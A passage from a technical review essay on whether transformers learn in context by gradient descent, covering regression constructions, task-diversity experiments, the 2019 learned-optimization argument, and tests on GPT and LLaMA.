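Gatmiry and colleagues proved a related theorem about linear transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. Under their assumptions, the weights with the lowest loss carry out one step of gradient descent per repetition, preconditioned by a matrix close to the inverse covariance of the inputs. For inputs that spread equally in all directions, they also proved that training gets close to these weights. They describe this as the first convergence result for a multilayer network in this setting.

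However, the theorem fixes most of the weights in advance, letting the layer change the *y* slots but not the *x* slots. This rules out GD++, so the theorem can't explain why the trained networks of von Oswald and colleagues, which had no such restriction, went beyond gradient descent. The theorem about the best weights also applies only to extremely long lists. With two repetitions and ten-dimensional inputs, its stated condition requires more than 600 million examples per list, compared with ten in the experiments. This requirement may only reflect the method of proof, but the theorem can't directly explain those experiments.

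### Predicting sequences

The networks in the 2022 experiments trained only on labelled pairs, so they could hardly have learned anything but regression. Language models instead train to predict the next token. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* reports experiments closer to this. Each sequence comes from its own randomly drawn system. In the basic case, each new vector is the previous one multiplied by the sequence's random orthogonal matrix, plus noise. Other versions hide part of the system's state or make its dynamics non-linear.

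To learn the matrix by regression, a network needs pairs of neighbouring vectors, but each token contains only one vector. Von Oswald's group had already seen a sign of how a network might form such pairs. When they put *x* and *y* in separate tokens in 2022, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer had become sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the loss dropped. They took this to mean that the first layer merges each pair and the second does the learning.

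The sequence experiments confirmed this for full transformers with seven layers, softmax attention and feed-forward networks. The group used linear probes, which are linear regressions trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors. A probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could recover the vector at position 49 almost perfectly, but not vectors much further back. The first layer also attended almost entirely to the current position and the one before it, whatever the data. This fixed pairing of neighbours causes errors on other kinds of input, as a later section explains.

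The theory also predicts when a network should look further back. If a system's state has 15 dimensions and each token contains only five numbers, one token isn't enough to determine the next, but three in a row generally are. When part of the state was hidden, the probes recovered several earlier vectors. This prediction is fairly impressive because nothing in the architecture forces the network to look back exactly as far as the regression requires.

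Pairing neighbours is also the first step of an induction head. A full induction head could handle these sequences differently, by finding the earlier vector most similar to the current one and predicting the vector that followed it. This requires a sharply peaked softmax, so the group tested for it by replacing one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. With large enough vectors, replacing any layer except the first hardly changed the loss, so the later layers can't be relying on sharp lookup, at least on these tasks. Nearest-match lookup would also work badly here, because its error grows with the dimension of the vectors, while the error of least squares barely does.

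### How well the later tests answer the objection

The 2023 experiments also provide better evidence about deep networks. With one linear layer, the trained weights again implement a single gradient step almost exactly, this time with a learned starting point as well as a learned step size. With six linear layers, the products of the weight matrices consisted mostly of blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix. The researchers replaced each such block with its average diagonal value and set everything else to zero, which reduced each attention head from 3,200 numbers to 16. The compressed network had almost the same loss as the original, and averaging its weights with the trained ones barely increased the loss.

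They then compared trained networks with the algorithm from their Proposition 2, which approximates the inverse matrix over several layers and finishes with one gradient step. They chose its settings to make the algorithm as accurate as possible, not to match the transformer, which matters for the objection. The error of a six-layer linear network still fell with sequence length almost exactly as the error of six steps of the algorithm did. Softmax transformers with three and seven layers likewise tracked three and seven steps. On the harder tasks, they had to supply the algorithm with the right features, such as the true non-linear transformation, so those comparisons leave out how the network finds the features itself.

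The group also probed each layer for the next vector in the sequence, which should become easier to read as the internal model improves. A second target was the current vector multiplied by the inverse matrix from the least-squares solution, which the layers should build up gradually according to Proposition 2. Both became easier to read with depth and with longer sequences, in linear and softmax networks.

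The next-vector probe is weak evidence, because any network that refines its prediction over several layers would pass it. The inverse-matrix probe is more specific, because the inverse is neither an input nor the answer. But every fast method for least squares involves the same inverse in some way, and a probe can't show that later layers use what it finds. Matching error curves share the weakness of the earliest experiments, although a match at several depths without fitting is much less likely to happen by chance.

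The compression result seems to me the most convincing evidence of structure, but it gives the least support to any particular algorithm. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* concedes that the 16-number formula is hard to interpret as mesa-optimization or to connect exactly with Proposition 2.

The objection is therefore much weaker as a criticism of tuning. It still applies to identification, because nobody has shown exactly which compact, iterative method deep linear networks learn for solving least squares.

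The group ran one more test of their hypothesis. If the layers of a transformer gradually approximate a least-squares solution, a layer that computes the solution outright should do better. They built such a layer, called the mesa-layer, and placed it after one ordinary softmax layer. This two-layer network had lower error than every other model they tried, including the seven-layer transformers. The result fits the hypothesis but adds little support to it, because a built-in optimal solver would help on these tasks whatever the ordinary transformer was doing.

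### Newton's method as a rival

Fu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different candidate. As Gatmiry and colleagues summarise their experiments, transformers can learn to emulate higher-order methods, such as Newton's method, that converge faster than gradient descent. One version of Newton's method finds the inverse of a matrix *A* by repeatedly improving a guess *M*:

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MAM$$

In the earlier example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), *A* is 5 and the correct prediction for 3 is 6. Starting from *M* = 0.1, Newton's method gives predictions of 3, 4.5, 5.625 and about 5.98. Gradient descent gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. Each step of gradient descent halves the error, while each step of Newton's method squares the error as a fraction of the correct prediction, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16.

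The two methods are hard to tell apart until they have run for many steps. The comparison is even harder when the alternative is a tuned method such as GD++ or Chebyshev iteration, which also converges faster than plain gradient descent. These difficulties are a good reason not to take "transformers learn by gradient descent" too literally for deep networks, even on linear regression.

### Softmax attention

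Even a single layer matches plain gradient descent imperfectly when it uses softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that a layer with one softmax head did worse than one gradient step and learned a noticeably different rule. Adding a second head closed much of the gap. The off-diagonal entries of the two heads' weights had opposite signs and summed to almost zero, which is the cancellation described in the previous section. Layer normalisation, another standard component, also reduced performance and weakened the match with gradient descent.

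A softmax layer may be doing something other than a poor imitation of linear attention, however. *Softmax ≥ Linear*, from October 2025, examines this on a classification task. Each list contains 100 labelled points on a sphere, and each point belongs to whichever of five hidden class directions is closest to it. The hidden directions change from list to list. A trained linear layer again behaved like one step of gradient descent, this time on a classification loss. A trained softmax layer mostly followed a different formula, in which the scores for the classes are

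$$c_\eta \sum_i y_i\, \frac{e^{c\,x_i\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{c\,x_j\cdot x}}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is a vector with a 1 in the position of example *i*'s class and zeros elsewhere. The number *c* controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance from the query, and *c*_η controls how confident the prediction is. With the values of *c* and *c*_η that gave the lowest loss in a search, the formula nearly matched the trained layer's loss and its probability for the correct class on each of 512 lists.

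In the paper's interpretation, the formula is one step of gradient descent on a linear model of transformed inputs, with the transformation defined by a similarity function called a kernel. The denominator acts as a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the query. Both features were useful. A softmax layer with *c* fixed at an unsuitable value did clearly worse. A kernel step with a constant step size was about as accurate as the full softmax layer but had a higher loss, because it was less confident on easy lists.

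But the formula is also a vote among the examples, weighted by their similarity to the query. *Softmax ≥ Linear* describes the usual trained behaviour as attending to similar examples and copying their labels. In some runs, the layer instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. As with kernel smoothing in the linear case, a single layer isn't enough to distinguish a weighted vote from gradient descent, and the paper leaves multi-layer networks to future work.

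## When does training produce a learning algorithm instead of memorised tasks?

Most of the networks described so far could not memorise their tasks, because every training list came with a new hidden rule. In the classification experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear*, for example, training used about 410 million different sets of class directions, far more than the weights could store. If the training data reuse a limited set of rules, a network can store them all and only has to recognise which one applies. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that diverse tasks push training towards a learned optimizer. Several groups have since varied the diversity of training tasks, though not to test that argument.

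### The 2019 argument

Hubinger and colleagues measured optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 therefore takes ten bits. In their model, training has *P* bits to spend and can spend them in two ways. It can tune the network's behaviour on each kind of task directly, or it can build a network that does *x* bits of optimization itself whenever it meets a task. Building such a network costs *f*(*x*) bits. The remaining bits have to cover all *N* kinds of task, so the total optimization that each task receives is

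$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The model assumes that training finds the *x* that maximizes this expression. As *N* grows, only the first term shrinks, because the network can apply all of its own optimization to whichever task it faces.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². The best *x* is then *N*/2, until building the optimizer uses up the whole budget.

| Kinds of task (*N*) | Bits done by the network (*x*) | Cost of building it (*x*²) | Tuning per task | Total per task |
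|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 |

With 10 kinds of task, the network contributes 5 of the 102.5 bits itself, and nearly all of its competence comes from tuning. With 50 kinds, it contributes 25 of 32.5 bits. Above about 63 kinds, none of its competence comes from tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The model assumes that each kind of task needs a completely different policy, so tuning for one never helps with another. It also assumes that the cost *f*(*x*) doesn't depend on *N*, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. Finally, it assumes that the two contributions add up and that every extra bit is worth the same. Hubinger and colleagues also admitted that *N* is vague, since the same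 environment can be divided into two kinds of task or into millions.

Their second argument was about compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a much shorter description of good behaviour than a list of the right actions. For a long maze, for instance, a list of every turn takes more space than a general method for solving mazes. Strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from this, because noise has no structure to exploit.

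*Risks from Learned Optimization* also lists reasons training might not produce an optimizer. A penalty on running time would favour precomputed answers over search. And because gradient descent improves a network in small steps, it may never reach an optimizer that helps only once most of its parts are in place.

### Counting regression tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) reported the most direct experiment on diversity in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used the familiar lists of (*x*, *y*) pairs, with eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 pairs per list and some noise, but they drew a fixed set of *M* hidden vectors before training and generated every training list from a vector in that set. They then tested the networks on new vectors.

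This set-up has two ideal solutions, and both use the examples in the input. The memorising solution stores all *M* vectors and averages them, with weights that fall exponentially with each vector's squared error on the examples. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The generalising solution is ridge regression (regularised least squares), which has the lowest possible loss on new tasks.

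For example, suppose a network has stored only the rules *y* = 2*x* and *y* = 5*x*, and the input contains the examples (1, 3), (2, 6) and (5, 15), followed by the query 4. The squared errors sum to 30 for the first rule and 120 for the second. The memorising solution therefore puts nearly all its weight on the first rule and predicts about 8. Least squares finds the true rule, *y* = 3*x*, and predicts 12, or slightly less with regularisation.

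The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million lists. With up to about 64 tasks, it closely matched the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To test whether there was a real boundary, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of lists per task. Below roughly 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), this encouraged memorisation. Above 2¹⁵ (32,768), it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

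A smaller network with four layers had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When the group raised the input dimension from 8 to 16 and then 32, using a larger network, the threshold only doubled each time the dimension doubled. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension, so the networks can't have succeeded by storing enough examples to cover it. The group also tested a version of the memorising solution that replaces each stored vector with a spread of nearby vectors. Even with the width of the spread chosen to work best on new tasks, this solution did worse than the transformer, so approximate memorisation of this kind doesn't explain the result either.

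*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows a similar split in a theoretical model, where the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls throughout training with 100.

### In-context learning that fades

The type of data matters as well as the number of tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning appears when training data are bursty (items occur in clusters) and include many rare classes. It was also stronger when an item's meaning varied. Ordinary language has all three features. For example, a name may appear ten times in one article and not at all in the next thousand.

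Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued these image-classification experiments for much longer in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each input contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find the matching images and copy their label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To see which it was doing, the group tested it on inputs that assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters at random, so that only a network that read the labels from the input could do better than chance.

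A 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters first learned to use the input, then lost this ability even as its training loss kept falling. The decline is surprising because copying from the input was enough to solve every training example. The 2022 experiments stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, while most of the later experiments ran for 50 million.

Making the network deeper didn't reliably prevent the decline in in-context learning. More diverse data slowed it. With the total number of images held at 256,000, training on 12,800 classes of 20 images each gave stronger and longer-lasting in-context learning than training on 1,600 classes of 160 images each. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline.

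In-context learning is sometimes replaced by a strategy that relies only partly on memory. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced the loss of in-context learning in a simpler setting, where the network ended up combining memorised associations with the labels in the input. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network used both this hybrid strategy and ordinary in-context learning.

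In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found even more strategies in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states. The network could identify which stored chain produced a sequence, or estimate the probabilities of the next state from the sequence alone. Either method could use single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which makes four algorithms. A weighted mixture of the four reproduced the network's predictions almost exactly, and the weights changed with the number of chains, the length of the input and the amount of training.

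Performance on new chains improved abruptly when the network was trained on around 64 chains. With 128 training chains, the network learned to handle new chains after about 600 steps, then got worse at them. Park and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and doubted that general claims about it would hold in every setting.

### Why the general solution comes first

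If memorising gives a lower training loss, it is odd that training finds the general solution at all, and odder that it often finds it first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictions. After *t* training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

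$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta}\big)$$

Here *L* is a solution's average loss on the training tasks and *K* is its complexity, with subscripts marking the generalising and memorising solutions. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. To estimate *K*, they wrote out the code and data that each solution needs, compressed them with several programs and took the smallest file size. The memorising solution has to include every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks.

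Early in training, *t* is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the general solution. The loss term grows with *t* and eventually outweighs it. Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta})}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Adding tasks increases the fraction in two ways, by making the memorising solution more complex and by reducing its advantage in loss. The exponent then magnifies this increase. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction would quadruple the takeover time. In their experiments, the takeover time did grow faster than the number of tasks.

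With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers across regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. But these results cover only inputs from the training tasks, and the formula uses compressed file size as a crude proxy for how hard something is for a transformer to implement.

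Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many tasks. In the Wurgaft urn experiments, networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising even when task diversity was high. If so, the threshold might be the level of diversity above which memorising takes longer than anyone has trained. Raventós and colleagues had considered this possibility and trained small networks four times longer. They found the same threshold, which makes short training a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

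Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the Markov chain task, which helps to explain why the earlier results look inconsistent. Below about 94 chains, their two-layer network memorised the chains without ever learning the best general method. Above that, it learned the general method first and started to memorise later. The delay before it memorised grew with the number of chains. Extrapolating from that growth, they estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains the network would never memorise, because it couldn't store that many.

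They explain the lower threshold by competition between a general circuit and a memorising one. Both contribute to the network's predictions, and whichever predicts better early on receives more of the training signal, which slows the other's learning. To test this, they slowed the training of the general circuit without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. These interventions are better evidence than a fitted curve because they changed how fast each circuit learned, and the threshold moved as the explanation predicts.

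Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a quite different explanation for regression, with no competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, a method that combines a fixed set of features and never learns new ones. As it receives more data, it fits the memorising solution piece by piece, starting with the simplest polynomials. It first learns the average training task. It then learns a term proportional to

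$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where *x* is the query. If the training tasks average to zero, this is exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent makes from *W* = 0, and it works on any task. Only later does the method learn the more complicated terms that pull its predictions towards the stored tasks. The general solution is therefore an unfinished version of the memorising one.

Those later terms depend on how far the set of training tasks departs from a normal distribution. A larger random sample usually departs less, which would explain why the number of tasks seemed to matter. Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on a fixed number of tasks, 256, and changing only the shape of the set. With ordinary random tasks, the network learned the general solution and then memorised. With tasks chosen so that their fourth-order statistics matched those of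 a normal distribution, it kept generalising until training ended. In three dimensions, a simpler model with fixed features generalised almost perfectly from just four well-chosen tasks, even after a billion samples.

The two explanations are hard to combine. Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for memorising and generalising, whereas kernel regression has only one solution at different stages of completion. The explanations come from different tasks, so each may be right for its own. Turnbull and Simon show that a model without any circuits can learn the general solution and then lose it, so this effect alone isn't evidence of competition between circuits.

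### How well the 2019 prediction holds up

In every setting described here, more tasks, classes or chains favoured methods that work on new ones, which fits the prediction about diversity. But a method that works on new tasks need not be an optimizer. In the Markov chain experiments, the best general method counts how often each state followed the current one, and involves no search. The experiments therefore support the weaker claim that diverse tasks favour reading the answer from the input over storing it in the weights. They also don't match the model's contrast between tuned behaviour and optimization at run time very well, because the memorising solution does some work on each input too. It has to identify which stored task the input comes from, which takes up to 14 bits of information when there are 16,384 tasks.

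The compression argument fits the early part of training, when the simpler solution tends to appear first. It also fits the effect of penalising large weights, which lowered the threshold in regression and preserved in-context learning in classification. Hubinger and colleagues expected larger networks to make optimizers easier to find, although they added that limited capacity encourages compressed solutions. In these experiments, extra capacity mostly helped memorisation. It raised the threshold for the small regression network, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. However, all of these networks were already large enough to learn the general solution, so larger networks could still make optimizers easier to find on harder problems.

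The toy model did not predict that a learned algorithm might disappear. With the values used above, the best *x* for 10 tasks is 5 whether *P* is 1,000 or 1,000,000. Extra training goes into tuning, and the amount of optimization the network itself does stays the same. This follows from the assumption that every bit is worth as much as the last. If each task needed only 100 bits, 1,000 bits of tuning would fully cover all ten tasks, and keeping the learned optimizer would have no benefit.

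The formula from Hubinger and colleagues also treats tuning and run-time optimization as contributions that add up. In the experiments, the two strategies often give different answers to the same question, and the network blends them or one replaces the other. Which strategy the network ends up using can depend on which develops faster. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that gradient descent may fail to reach a good optimizer, but their formula assumes that training always finds the best split between the two.

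None of the thresholds applies directly to language models. They range from about 64 chains to more than 16,000 regression tasks, and they shift with the size of the network, the penalty on weights and the length of training. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them, and Hubinger and colleagues had the same difficulty with *N*. Turnbull and Simon's results suggest that a count would be the wrong measure even if it were possible. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) instead defines diversity by the directions in which tasks can vary, and shows that diversity in this sense lets a model handle tasks that had no chance of appearing in training.

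Text also mixes conditions that the experiments kept apart. Some words and facts are extremely common, while most are rare. In the image experiments of Stephanie Chan's group, data skewed in this way let one network learn both in its weights and in context. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues elicited similar versions of both behaviours in a large language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts. A language model may therefore have no single threshold, because it could memorise some tasks and learn others from the prompt.

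Applying these results to agents is an even larger step. In regression, one short algorithm solves every task, and a single attention layer can carry out a useful version of it, so *f*(*x*) is small. An agent that plans has to predict the consequences of its actions and compare alternatives, and nobody knows how much training it takes to learn to do this from scratch. Hubinger and colleagues used Go and chess as examples of tasks that need search, but in the best systems of the time, programmers had written the search by hand. The experiments on regression and Markov chains show how task diversity affects learning when the general solution is easy to learn, but they don't provide an estimate of *f*(*x*) when that solution is hard to learn.

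## Do large language models learn in context this way?

The strongest claim, that a few-shot prompt does to a language model what fine-tuning would do, is probably false. (Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a task, which changes the model's weights.) A language model might still fit some smaller model to its prompt, as the regression transformers do, but studies of pretrained models haven't found one that does.

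### The claim that GPT fine-tunes itself

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. In the subtitle of an early version, they wrote that language models "secretly" perform gradient descent, which they softened to "implicitly" in a revision.

Their derivation starts from an attention head reading a few-shot prompt. The head attends to the tokens of the worked examples, *X*′, and to the tokens of the question, *X*. Without the softmax and a scaling factor, its output for a query vector *q* splits into two parts:

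$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

*W*_ZSL is what the head would apply with no examples in the prompt ("zero-shot learning"), and Δ*W*_ICL is what the examples add. It is a sum of products, each a value vector times a key vector. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, each an error times an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors "meta-gradients", which the model computes from the examples and applies to itself.

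This is the same regrouping used for fast weights, and it also doesn't show that a layer performs gradient descent, because the values need not be errors. In the earlier example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), if *W* is already 2, the correct rule, both errors are zero, so a gradient step doesn't change *W* and the prediction for 3 stays at 6. A layer that uses the targets as values would add 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 to *W*, raising it to 3 and the prediction to 9. That layer fits the formula too, even though it makes a correct prediction wrong. Since the derivation covers every linear attention layer, useful or not, the claim about GPT has to rest on experiments.

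Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned the same model on the same examples and compared the results. To make the comparison closer, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and trained on each example once, in the order of the prompt.

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
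|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

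Each score is above its baseline, but most are low. Identical changes would have a similarity of 1, and a similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of almost 80 degrees.

The first measure is high partly because the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model got 70.5% of the answers right with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. Any method that is right 92.7% of the time will make most of the corrections that fine-tuning makes, and the prompt made 91.8% of them. The overlap is more informative on SST5, where the prompt made 66.7% of fine-tuning's corrections with an accuracy of only 45.0%. But the difference in accuracy between the prompt and fine-tuning is a problem for the theory, because an implicit version of this fine-tuning should perform about as well as the explicit version.

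They also used the theory to design a new attention layer. Momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, carries part of each earlier update forward, so they added a decaying average of past value vectors to the attention output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the extra term also makes attention favour recent tokens, and they mention that earlier work had found this helpful for language modelling. That could explain the improvement without gradient descent.

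### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai's group had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output, which can make unrelated changes look alike. For example, if the effects of prompting and fine-tuning are two unrelated random vectors, *r* and *r*′, each added to a zero-shot output *z*, plain subtraction gives back *r* and *r*′, whose similarity is about zero. Scaling first leaves some of *z* in both differences. When the random vectors are about 1.7 times as long as *z*, the differences point along *r* − *z* and *r*′ − *z*, and their similarity is about 0.25, higher than either score that Dai's group reported. Without the scaling, the average similarity for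 the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also added a baseline that the original study lacked, a transformer with random weights. This network can't learn in context, so any resemblance between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning it can't come from a learned optimizer. For the second measure below, they compared the changes in attention weights instead of the weights themselves, because most of a model's attention pattern is the same with or without examples. The table averages their scores over five datasets.

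| Similarity between prompting and fine-tuning | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.220 | 0.150 |

Training makes no difference to the similarity score for attention outputs, so that score is no evidence that GPT learned to do gradient descent. The result for attention weights is less clear. The trained model scores higher on average, but most of its lead comes from SST5, and the random network is slightly ahead on two of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues summarise their finding as untrained models scoring at least as well as trained ones, which fits the result for attention outputs better than the one for attention weights.

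Their other objection concerns the order of computation. Fine-tuning measures the error at the model's final output and passes it back through all the layers, so the change to layer 5 depends on the layers after it. In a forward pass, layer 5 finishes before layer 6 starts. The prompt therefore can't produce the true gradient for layer 5 unless the earlier layers contain some stand-in for the later ones. Panigrahi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can in principle simulate the training of a smaller transformer inside its forward pass, but Deutch's group knew of no sign that real models do this.

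They tried a version of gradient descent without this problem. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates the layer using only the error of that prediction. This came closer to in-context learning than ordinary fine-tuning did. Averaged over the six datasets, similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. The scores are still low, and the group warned that the new method also makes larger updates, which might account for some of the increase.

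None of this contradicts the regression results. In von Oswald's construction, the transformer takes gradient steps on a small linear model whose gradient is a simple formula. Dai claims that the transformer takes gradient steps on itself, and its own gradient is far more complicated. The two claims have little in common beyond the phrase "gradient descent", so evidence for the first gives little support to the second.

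### Tests on LLaMA

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) draw a related distinction between two hypotheses. The first is that some set of weights lets a transformer run gradient descent on a given task. The second is that training a language model on ordinary text produces such weights. The earlier regression networks support only the first, because their training data consisted entirely of examples followed by a question, and very little ordinary text has that form.

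Some of their arguments compare the weights of real models with the one-layer construction. If the construction's token vectors had as many dimensions as LLaMA's, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key matrix would be zero, while the real matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rewriting the vectors in different coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. They also object that the construction's step size depends on the number of examples, which a language model isn't given in advance. Softmax attention partly answers this objection, since its weights sum to one regardless of the number of examples.

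Their experiments are more persuasive. They gave LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters) one to eight examples from each of four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, which was a guess at where a smaller inner model might be. They compared the ten most probable next tokens as well as accuracy, because two methods can reach the same answer for different reasons.

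Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on every measure. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the predictions less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 512 examples was about as accurate as a prompt with only a few. Increasing the fine-tuning examples from 8 to 512 raised accuracy from 42% to 69% on AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, and from 49% to 75% on SST2. The gap between the two methods was about the same in three smaller models.

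This is good evidence that prompting isn't equivalent to standard fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about whether a smaller model is hidden inside LLaMA, because Shen's group couldn't test every subset of the weights, and the inner model in the regression experiments existed only in the vectors, not in any one weight matrix that someone could fine-tune.

Shen's group also argued from the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients, so the order can't matter, but shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent does depend on order if it processes the examples one at a time, as it did in the experiments by Dai's group. Shen's group did test such variants, using eight AGNews examples in ten different orders, and LLaMA's predictions varied much more under prompting than under any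 form of fine-tuning they tested.

This doesn't quite answer the reply. The fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes over the examples, and its sensitivity to order shrank during training. Dai's claim concerns a single pass, where order should have a larger effect. Order sensitivity therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent, but not every sequential version. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), which studied how well pretrained language models do regression from examples in the prompt, still called the models' use of gradient descent "a topic of debate".

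### Learning a task or recognising it

In the GPT-3 prompt described earlier, a few English words and their French equivalents precede "cheese =>". Optimizing on those pairs alone could not produce "fromage", because the word isn't in them. It must already be stored in the model's weights. The model can infer from the examples that the user wants a French translation rather than, say, a definition or a rhyme.

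Regression is the opposite case, because the network has to infer *w* from the pairs. The mechanism that solves the regression task therefore may not explain the translation prompt. Shen's group reached a similar view from their results, suggesting that LLaMA may recognise the task from the examples and then rely on what it learned in training.

However, this argument doesn't exclude gradient descent, because fine-tuning on a few translation pairs would also mostly bring out French that the model already knew. If a language model runs some optimization on a prompt like this one, the optimization only has to select a task, which is a much smaller job than learning one.

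Xie and colleagues (2021) turned the idea of selecting a task into a theory. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, the model uses the examples to infer a hidden concept, or task, that it learned in training. In symbols, the prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{examples, question}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, task})\;P(\text{task}\mid\text{examples})$$

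Suppose the first example is "table => table". This fits both translating into French and copying the word. If the two tasks start out equally likely, and the example has a probability of 1 under copying and 0.5 under translation, copying now has a probability of two thirds. A second example, "cat => chat", is impossible under copying, so all the probability moves to translation, even though neither example taught the model any French.

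Xie's group tested the theory on a small synthetic dataset, so it too lacks direct evidence from large models. But the memorising solution in the regression experiments does the same calculation over stored tasks, and the networks of Raventós and colleagues closely matched that solution when trained on few tasks.

The Bayesian account describes which answer the model reaches and gradient descent describes how it gets there, so both can be true of the same model. In linear regression with normally distributed tasks and noise, the Bayesian answer is regularised least squares, and enough steps of gradient descent on the regularised loss will find it. A language model could approximate the Bayesian average over tasks in several ways. The simplest would be to add up the evidence for each task, which attention can do without an error signal or repeated correction.

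### Which attention heads do the work

Olsson and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for in-context learning and proposed induction heads, which detect repeated patterns in the text. They argued that these heads do more than copy literally, and that they play a major role in in-context learning in both small and large models. Their best evidence came from small models with only attention layers, where in-context learning improved when induction heads formed during training and got worse when the researchers disabled them.

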